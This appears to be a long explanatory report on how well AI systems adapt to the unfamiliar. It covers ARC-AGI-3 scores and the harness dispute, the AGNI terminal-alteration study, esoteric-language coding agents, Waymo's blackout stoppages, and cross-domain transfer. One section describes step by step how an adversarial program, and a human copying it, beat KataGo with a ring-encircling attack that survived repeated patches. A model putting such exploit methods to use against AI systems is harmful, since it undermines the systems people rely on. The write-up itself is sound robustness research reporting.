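The Standard harness is the same for every model, while an adapter runs a model with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize published both scores for GPT-6 Astra. For the November models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score each and does not name the harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from OpenAI's adapter. ARC Prize gave the same model 70.3% on the Standard harness. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness, so its 97.7% presumably comes from an adapter. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% is probably an adapter score too, but that is a guess.

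Many news reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had printed the comparison itself, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is a large improvement but well short of a full score.

### What should a model remember between moves?

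On the Standard harness, a model keeps its notes from one move to the next but loses its private reasoning. OpenAI said in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 screens.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that these restrictions caused much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble. The model lost the reasoning behind its earlier moves, so it had to work out the game afresh on every move. OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarised the older part of the record instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It finished all six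 levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness.

OpenAI defends these settings by saying it trains its models with them and uses them in its products. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard setup so that comparisons between companies are fair. It also thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

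Chollet then gave OpenAI most of what it wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He admitted that accepting such settings could make comparisons between companies less equal. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result.

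Whether GPT-6 Astra used the adapter or the Standard harness made a bigger difference than its reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both, it was also more than three times as fast with the adapter.

The adapter seems the fairer test for comparing AI with people. The Standard harness is rather like making a player leave the room after every move and start again from written notes, and ARC Prize did not test people that way. It is less obvious which harness is better for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine points on the Standard harness, but loses by about two if its 97.7% is an adapter score. A shared harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit one company's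 training better than another's. The Standard harness does test a useful skill, since a model that works on a task for weeks will have to decide what to write down.

Chollet's rule excludes a third kind of harness, which supplies a strategy. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness. The higher score is inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better score. The public games are also easier, and anyone can study them. But the gain is so large that in July GPT-5.6 Sol probably had much of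 the reasoning ability it needed and did not apply it in an organised way by itself.

### The notes Astra wrote for itself

On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could retain only the information about a game that it wrote in its notes. It developed a shorthand for them, a bit like algebra, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise than those of other models.

In s5i5, one of the games, the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. While playing it, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. The plan was to lengthen the colour 8 mechanism to three units, retract the colour 10 mechanism to two, and then shorten the colour 8 mechanism to one. Another note from that game listed places to click, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, Astra recorded the player's state as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P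 is the player's position and "empty" means it was carrying nothing.

These notes reduce a screen of 4,096 coloured cells to a few objects and what the player can do with them. Nobody gave Astra the notation. ARC Prize had seen early signs of this in July, when Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In tu93, the maze, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for fighting guards and one to model the moving patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is good evidence that Astra was working out rules rather than trying moves until something happened, because a prediction about the next screen can turn out to be wrong. The human testers had no programming tools or scratch paper, so Astra's performance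 in PRO-LONG is weak evidence of how it compares with them.

Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that an AI might eventually finish the games but would need far more exploration than a person. That had been true of earlier systems. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition both tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. The leading models of 2026, by contrast, tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. With OpenAI's adapter, it took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

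This comparison measures experience, not total effort. It excludes the model's pretraining and any thinking it does before a move, even though it can consider hundreds of possible moves before making one.

Astra was also expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost nearly 20 times as much per game as a person who finished. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the energy a human brain uses during one game, which would be less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The comparison with wages is more informative, because the price of running Astra covers much more than electricity.

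### Did the models practise on similar games?

Memorising the public games would not have been enough for a high score, because the private games are of a different kind. But a developer could have trained a model on generated games in the same general style, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, and it did much better than earlier models. Anthropic has not explained why, but The Decoder suggests that training on similar games is a plausible reason.

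On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30%, against about 20% for Anthropic's larger Fable-class models. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, it tied with Fable 5, and it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle built from common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from that genre of game, although they can't show what data Anthropic used.

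A model that does well on the older puzzles may still do badly on the games. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That gap could come from practice on similar games, different harnesses, or a real difference in how well the two models explore.

Specialised systems can do well at the games too. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. The team's entry in June was a small open-source language model that treated each game as a programming problem, according to ARC Prize. The competition uses a different set of private games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But a system designed for these games can evidently finish many it has never seen, without being a general intelligence. It still has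 to work out each new game, which is a real form of adaptation, though people chose its method.

The case for broader ability is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, because the same model writes software and does mathematics, and no one had to build a strategy for ARC-AGI-3 around it. It remains uncertain how much of its score came from practice on similar games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet expected a leading model to reach the top of the scale in about a year, depending on how much developers explicitly targeted the test. GPT-6 Astra did it in about six months. Chollet said afterwards that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated, and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. The miss is hard to interpret, because either a faster rise in general ability or heavier targeting could have brought the date forward.

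### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize described Astra's result as a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do. When it launched the games, it had said that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI. In April it had cited the gap between human and AI scores as proof that AGI had not arrived, since the gap showed that AI did not learn as well as people do. Closing the gap removes that proof without showing that AGI has arrived, because there may be plenty of other things that AI still can't learn.

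ARC Prize openly treats the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. A critic could complain that the foundation will always find another test, but that seems reasonable as long as it can find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the best models do not. If it ran out of them, its definition of AGI would be close to met. The foundation also thinks an AGI should solve the existing games on the Standard harness, which no model had done by November, when the best score was 79%.

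ARC Prize's main reason is that the games are much simpler than the real world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing moves until the player does, so a model has no time limit for thinking. Every game has a fixed goal, and the designers have checked that people can reach it. Few jobs are like that. A new manager may have to decide what the goal should be, while colleagues react to every move and some of what they say is wrong. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the model's perfect score and users' complaints about its failures.

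A player in these games also knows from the start that the rules are unknown and must be worked out first, while the robot in the kitchen with brown tap water gets no such warning.

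## What happens when a familiar task changes without warning?

It is fairly easy to test how AI agents handle an unexpected change. Many agents work in a terminal, a text window where the user controls a computer by typing commands. They sort files, repair programs or start a web server. A tester can change one thing about the computer without telling the agent, then see whether it still finishes the job.

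Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models this way in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using a method they call Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI).

### Breaking one assumption

Suppose an agent has to produce a file, and saves it in a folder called "workspace". The instructions never promised that the agent could write to that folder. It simply assumed so, because such folders usually allow it. AGNI makes the folder read-only and leaves the instructions alone. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main model in the spring of 2026, does most of the work:

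1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists what they relied on without any promise in the instructions, such as a folder that accepts new files.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of those assumptions, alters the computer accordingly, and writes a new solution that copes with the change.
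4. AGNI runs the old and new solutions on the altered computer. It keeps the change only if the old solution fails and the new one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight more times, without being told about the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must show that the model dealt with the obstacle, and AGNI drops the task if any attempt cheats.

The goal and the script that checks the result stay the same. An agent that encounters the read-only folder can pass by restoring write access and then saving the file, but AGNI accepts any honest solution.

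Singh and colleagues altered terminal tasks from three existing collections, producing 345 pairs of original and altered tasks. Some alterations block a command, and others change a hidden setting or the way a file stores its text.

### The adaptation gap

The adaptation gap is the drop in success between the two versions:

$$\Delta = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{altered}}$$

$P$ is the percentage of attempts that succeed, with five attempts at each task. On tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 succeeded 97.0% of the time on the originals and 74.5% on the altered versions, so its gap was 22.5 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2, which is harder, it went from 88.8% to 79.7%, a gap of 9.1 points. These are the results for five of the seven models, in percent:

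| Model | Endless Terminals, gap | Original | Altered | Terminal-Bench 2, gap | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.1 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 | 94.5 | 61.9 | 29.3 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 12.4 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 89.4 | 74.2 | 12.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 14.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

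A model's skill at the original tasks is a poor predictor of how well it copes with the change. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but twelve points lower on the altered ones.

The gap can also mislead when a model was weak to begin with. Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps on Terminal-Bench 2, but Mistral lost two-thirds of its successes and Kimi about a sixth.

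### Seeing the problem and finding its cause

One altered task asks the agent to count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated its zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right answers. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it kept running the same kind of search and finally reported that the words weren't there.

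This pattern is common in the weaker models. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to assess how far each attempt at the altered Endless Terminals tasks got. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 detected a problem about equally often, in roughly 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 found the cause in 78.5% of attempts and got past the obstacle in 77.5%, while Grok found the cause in 55.3% and got past it in 47.1%. In 41% of its attempts, Grok also repeated an approach that had already failed, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

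Telling the agent what has changed, but not what to do about it, helps a great deal. On the Endless Terminals tasks, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the drop in performance, with individual models ranging from 59% to 82%. For example, a model that fell from 90% to 60% and then rose to 81% with this information would have recovered 70% of the drop. The models usually detected that something was wrong without being told, so most of the benefit probably came from being told the cause.

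More than a quarter of the gap remained even when the agents knew exactly what had changed. So some of the drop has little to do with surprise, because an altered task contains an extra obstacle that makes it harder.

### Can training close the gap?

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,000 unaltered tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original Endless Terminals tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones, so the gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

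The researchers then replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half. Success on altered tasks that the model had not trained on rose to 29.5%, and success on the original tasks did not fall. When the model also had to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising, success on the untrained altered tasks reached 37.9%.

Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. With one such reward, the model learned to diagnose or revise soon after a failure 88% of the time, up from 31.5%, but it didn't get better at adapting, and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

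It is unclear how far these gains extend, because AGNI generated the altered tasks for both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned the kinds of changes AGNI makes. On altered tasks from a different collection, training with altered tasks raised the model's success rate only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Training without altered tasks can also help. ECHO, a method that trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, brought success on altered Endless Terminals tasks to 26.3%. This makes sense, since the model can compare its prediction with the actual output.

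### Does the study exaggerate the problem?

AGNI discards every change that leaves the old solution working, so a drop in success is almost guaranteed. Most changes to a real computer break nothing. If one job in 50 ran into a change like those AGNI keeps, and the others went as usual, GPT-5.5's success rate on Endless Terminals tasks would fall from 97.0% to about 96.6%. The drop under AGNI's changes therefore measures how well a model recovers when something has broken, not how often that happens. The selection is much less of a problem for comparing models or judging whether one can recover at all.

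GPT-5.5's role in building the tasks is harder to assess, because it could bias the results in either direction. AGNI targets assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which should hurt it more than other models. But AGNI also discards every change that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts, so the hardest changes for that model never appear in the test. The changes were at least relevant to the other models, which encountered the altered part of the computer in more than 90% of their attempts.

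GPT-5.5 also rated the changes for plausibility, giving 72% of them at least four out of five. This is weak evidence that the changes are realistic, since a model may well give high ratings to problems it invented.

The newest systems in the study are GPT-5.5 and a July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so Astra and its successors would probably cope better with an altered terminal too. But a player in those games expects something new, so the scores can't show how much of the gap remains when nobody mentions the change.

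### Easy problems in strange languages

Models can also struggle when the change is obvious. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match, in different programming languages. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, which are among the most widely used languages, but scores ranged from 0% to about 11% in five languages that hardly anyone uses.

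People invented these languages mostly as jokes or puzzles. A program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play, and one in Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. To move a number into the next cell, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which repeats four steps until the current cell reaches zero: subtract one, step right, add one, and step back.

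All five languages can express any program that Python can, so the problems can still be solved. But models have been trained on far less code written in them. The code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged Python in May 2026, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

The prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 11.2%, in the language Befunge-98, after software had run its programs and returned the errors for up to five rounds. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. In Brainfuck the models tended to write valid programs that did the wrong thing, while in Whitespace they often failed to write a valid program.

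This looked like strong evidence that models depend on familiar material. The *EsoLang-Bench* abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already knows and do not produce genuine learning.

### The same problems with tools

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models working as coding agents on the problems. An agent could write files, run programs as often as it liked, and keep its work from one problem to the next. It had three chances to submit each solution, and was told only how many of six hidden tests the solution had passed. The study used four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs run slowly.

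GPT-5.4 now averaged 99.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

The agents managed this in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 largely by writing Python programs that generated the code, a method nobody had suggested to them. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters by hand, and the solution failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. Python lets the agent name each memory cell and reuse working code, so it no longer has to count every step left and right between cells.

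Sharma and colleagues then banned the trick on the two languages. The number of Brainfuck problems that GPT-5.4 solved illustrates how much each kind of help contributed:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write an answer from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it after errors, for up to five rounds | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
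| Work as an agent and generate Brainfuck with other code | 79 |

The first two rows come from the earlier study, whose setup differed in other ways, so the differences between the rows are only approximate. Being free to test and revise seems to explain much of the improvement, and using Python to generate the code seems to explain most of the rest. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it used JavaScript or Rust instead of Python to generate Brainfuck.

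### What a test without tools can show

GPT-5.4's two solved problems were a fair measure of how well it writes Brainfuck when it can't test its code, but a very bad measure of whether it could solve the problems. Few human programmers would do well under the same conditions, which no employer would impose. A low score without tools is only a lower bound on what a system can do, and in this case it understated GPT-5.4's ability by almost 100 percentage points.

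Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this more generally in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They point out that some problems need facts from after a model's training, or exact calculations that its weights can't perform reliably. A search engine or a calculator will handle those cases, but no adjustment of the weights will. They admit that the formal version of the claim is true by design, since adding tools can only add to what a system can reach.

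The programming language Brainfuck is a more interesting case because the models in the original tests already had its documentation. The tools helped by letting the agent check its guesses about how the language behaves, not by supplying a missing fact. This turned an unfamiliar job into one the agent was good at.

The agent may have avoided the unfamiliar part of the task by not learning to write Brainfuck, but it still adapted. It had to understand the language well enough to write a program that generates it, and it combined familiar skills in a new way. A better objection is that the languages are not all that new. They are public and documented, and the leading companies don't reveal their training data, so Sharma and colleagues avoid claiming that the languages are out-of-distribution in any strict sense.

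Tools don't help every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same tools as Opus and solved 4 Brainfuck problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12, and its score didn't change when Sharma and colleagues gave it written advice to generate the code. When they gave both models a small library of working Python helpers that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64 problems and Haiku solved only 7. Sonnet could evidently use the helpers but not build them itself. The agents in the AGNI study also had a full terminal, and they often failed because they never worked out what had gone wrong.

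The coding agents also had two advantages that many workers lack. They knew from the start that the language was strange, and their failed experiments did no harm. A program can crash 200 times before it works, but a surgeon or a driver who learned through repeated failure would put people in danger.

### An opponent who looks for the gaps

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. By 2022, the leading Go programs were far stronger than any human, but an opponent's unexpected strategy could still defeat one of them, KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how a rival program trained specifically to beat KataGo found a way to win that people could copy.

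The attacker first builds a small group of stones and lets the program surround it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and the program fails to defend it until it is too late. In one game, the human player had loosely enclosed the ring by move 133. By move 189 the program could no longer save the ring, although there were still open points around it, and the human eventually captured it.

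The human, a Go expert on the research team, beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings that top professionals normally can't beat. The same player also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. The rules hadn't changed, and every stone was visible. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and a player that strong would rarely have had a reason to play this way.

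KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained their attacking program further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and the program won 65% of games with a new form of the ring attack. The developer added positions from that attack too. After more training, the attacking program won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with a larger, more oblong ring, even when KataGo searched much more deeply before each move.

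The repairs helped somewhat, since the new attacks won less often than the original attack had against an unrepaired KataGo. But with each repair, KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings but not about the danger of rings in general. The researchers also found that KataGo could be lured into giving away two stones, an unrelated weakness.

An attacker who can practise endlessly against a fixed program is about the hardest test there is, and few systems will face one unless fraudsters or hackers target them. These results also come from specialised game programs of several years ago, so they don't show that a language model of late 2026 would be as slow to notice that it was being surrounded.

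### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

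But a car that reached a dark traffic signal would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived together and created a backlog, which left cars stopped in the road until they received an answer.

Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*; The Voice of San Francisco gives the exact number as 1,593. Many cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo had only a little over 800 in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Some accounts mistakenly reported the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

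As a result, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 public hearing. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo.

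Passing unusual cases to a person usually takes very few people because the cases arrive at different times, but a disaster gives a whole fleet of self-driving cars the same problem at once. Suppose each of 800 cars asks for help once in ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. On average, fewer than two workers would be busy at any time. If a power cut made every car ask once in five minutes, the company would need 160 workers. This example is hypothetical, but KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

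In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should make companies keep backup remote workers for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in the same article that after a blackout like the one in San Francisco, regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

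The cars did get through thousands of dark junctions, and human drivers were stuck in the gridlock too. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, so a car can have a very good record in ordinary driving and still have trouble with rare events.

Still, engineers did most of the adapting afterwards. Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also changed how it staffs emergencies.

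The next surprise came in November 2026, when several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company suspended its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it stopped all its cars in the city before more storms arrived and gave no date for their return (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Staying off a flooded road is often the right decision, but here the company had to make it for the whole fleet.

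## Do AI systems carry what they learn into other fields and later tasks?

An AI system would need less help from its engineers than Waymo's cars did if training in one field also made it better in others (called transfer) and if it kept the skills it learned on the job. In experiments on small models, skill transfers fairly well between mathematics and programming but hardly at all to subjects such as law and medicine. The leading agents remember things from one task to the next, but so far this seems to save them time more than it improves their finished work.

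### Training in one field and testing in others

Researchers measure transfer by testing a model in several fields, training it on problems from only one of them, and testing it again. Such experiments are relatively uncommon. Most open research trains on a single field, typically code or mathematics, and reports gains in that same field, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026).

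In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each. One copy practised mathematics, one programming, and one knowledge-heavy questions from other subjects. Maths practice also improved programming, but both maths and programming practice lowered scores on tests of medicine, law and finance. The copy that practised knowledge-heavy questions got better at maths but worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues think maths practice helped with programming because both proceed by exact steps, while law and medicine share no method that a model could carry from one to the other.

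They also compared 18 published models of up to 32 billion weights with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, models trained only on code gained 9.5 percentage points on code and 15.4 on maths, while models trained on maths, code or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge-heavy tests. These averages are unreliable because eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field, and without the two largest gains, the average change in a model's own field would be slightly negative. The three trained copies are better evidence because they differed only in what they were trained on.

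Other researchers found transfer in less obvious places. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, trained a model on games that software can generate and check, and its accuracy at algebra nearly doubled. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found that practice in any of four fields improved maths, while logic and puzzles gained little from the others. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that maths practice helped with puzzles but hurt programming, which seems to contradict Hu and colleagues. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

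| Study | Weights | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 billion | Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 billion | Games | ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | Logic | Maths | 36.4 | 60.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | Maths | Logic | 21.3 | 30.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | Maths | Puzzles | 9.1 | 24.1 |
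| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | Number game | Programming | 67.5 | 29.6 |

Some of the programming losses probably don't reflect lost skill. In another of Li and colleagues' runs, ordinary maths practice raised the score on one set of short Python exercises from 70% to 82% and lowered it on a similar set from 65% to 39%. A model that had forgotten how to program would have done badly on both. Li and colleagues found that scores collapse when the layout of the prompt differs between training and testing. After practising code, their model also tended to answer other questions in a form the grading software couldn't read.

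*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these studies, covering six fields and models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models got better at maths, code and science after training in other fields. They improved substantially at logic, reading tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) only when trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this is because pretraining includes a lot of maths, code and science and much less of the other three.

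### New skills or old ones?

Some of this apparent transfer may come from skills the models already had. Most of these experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, and Cheng and colleagues point to earlier studies in which Qwen models got better at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that practice on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model grading the answers, improved maths performance nearly as much as practice on maths did. Chat prompts can't have taught the models much maths, so the models more likely learned it in pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning got them to use it.

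Yang and colleagues' science results have a similar problem. GPQA, their science test, has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Their model started at around 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable answer. Training on maths raised the score to 20%, training on logic to 22% and training on puzzles to 29%. Only training on science took it well above guessing, to 37%. The other gains seem to be weak evidence that reasoning skills transferred to science.

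Drawing out a skill the model already has is as useful to users as teaching it a new one, but it can't help much in fields that pretraining barely covered, and unforeseen problems are more likely to come from those fields. Logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth are a better test, since the model started out poor at them. Maths practice raised the puzzle score of Yang and colleagues' model from 21% to 30%, while practice on the puzzles themselves raised it to 98%.

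### Why small models may mislead

None of the models in these training experiments had more than 32 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The companies with the largest models seem not to have published a comparable experiment. Those companies also train their models on many fields at once and for far longer, so results from a small model trained on a few thousand problems of one kind may be a poor guide to how the largest models behave.

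Small models can be very brittle. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three of them on ARC-style puzzles and found that accuracy fell sharply when the rule stayed the same and only the grid size changed. This result is a poor guide to the leading models, which now solve more than 95% of ARC-AGI-2.

The evidence on whether larger models transfer learning better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that in larger versions of the same model, gains in the trained field grew more than gains elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion weights. But when they trained a model of each size on all six fields and gave it two general tests chosen to be unfamiliar, the larger one compared better with its rivals. The smaller model did slightly worse on both tests than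 the best rival with narrower training, while the larger one tied with its best rival on one test and beat it by 5.5 points on the other.

That fits Amodei's view that reinforcement learning will generalise better as the range of tasks widens. But the comparison is weak, because different teams trained the competing models and the test that showed the improvement includes some maths and programming.

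### Why do scores on different tests rise together?

Leading models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in another fairly well.

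The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Software finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks.

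The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so it can't show that models have a single general ability. Other analyses estimate how many numbers are needed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one dominant dimension and a smaller second one, named after Anthropic's Claude models. *ADELE technical blog* notes that other studies have found one to three dimensions, depending on which models and benchmarks they included.

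Even a single dominant dimension in models' scores might not reflect transfer between fields. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to be better at spelling, because feet grow and spelling improves with age. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and practice on more kinds of tasks, so their scores would rise together even if practice in one field did nothing for any other.

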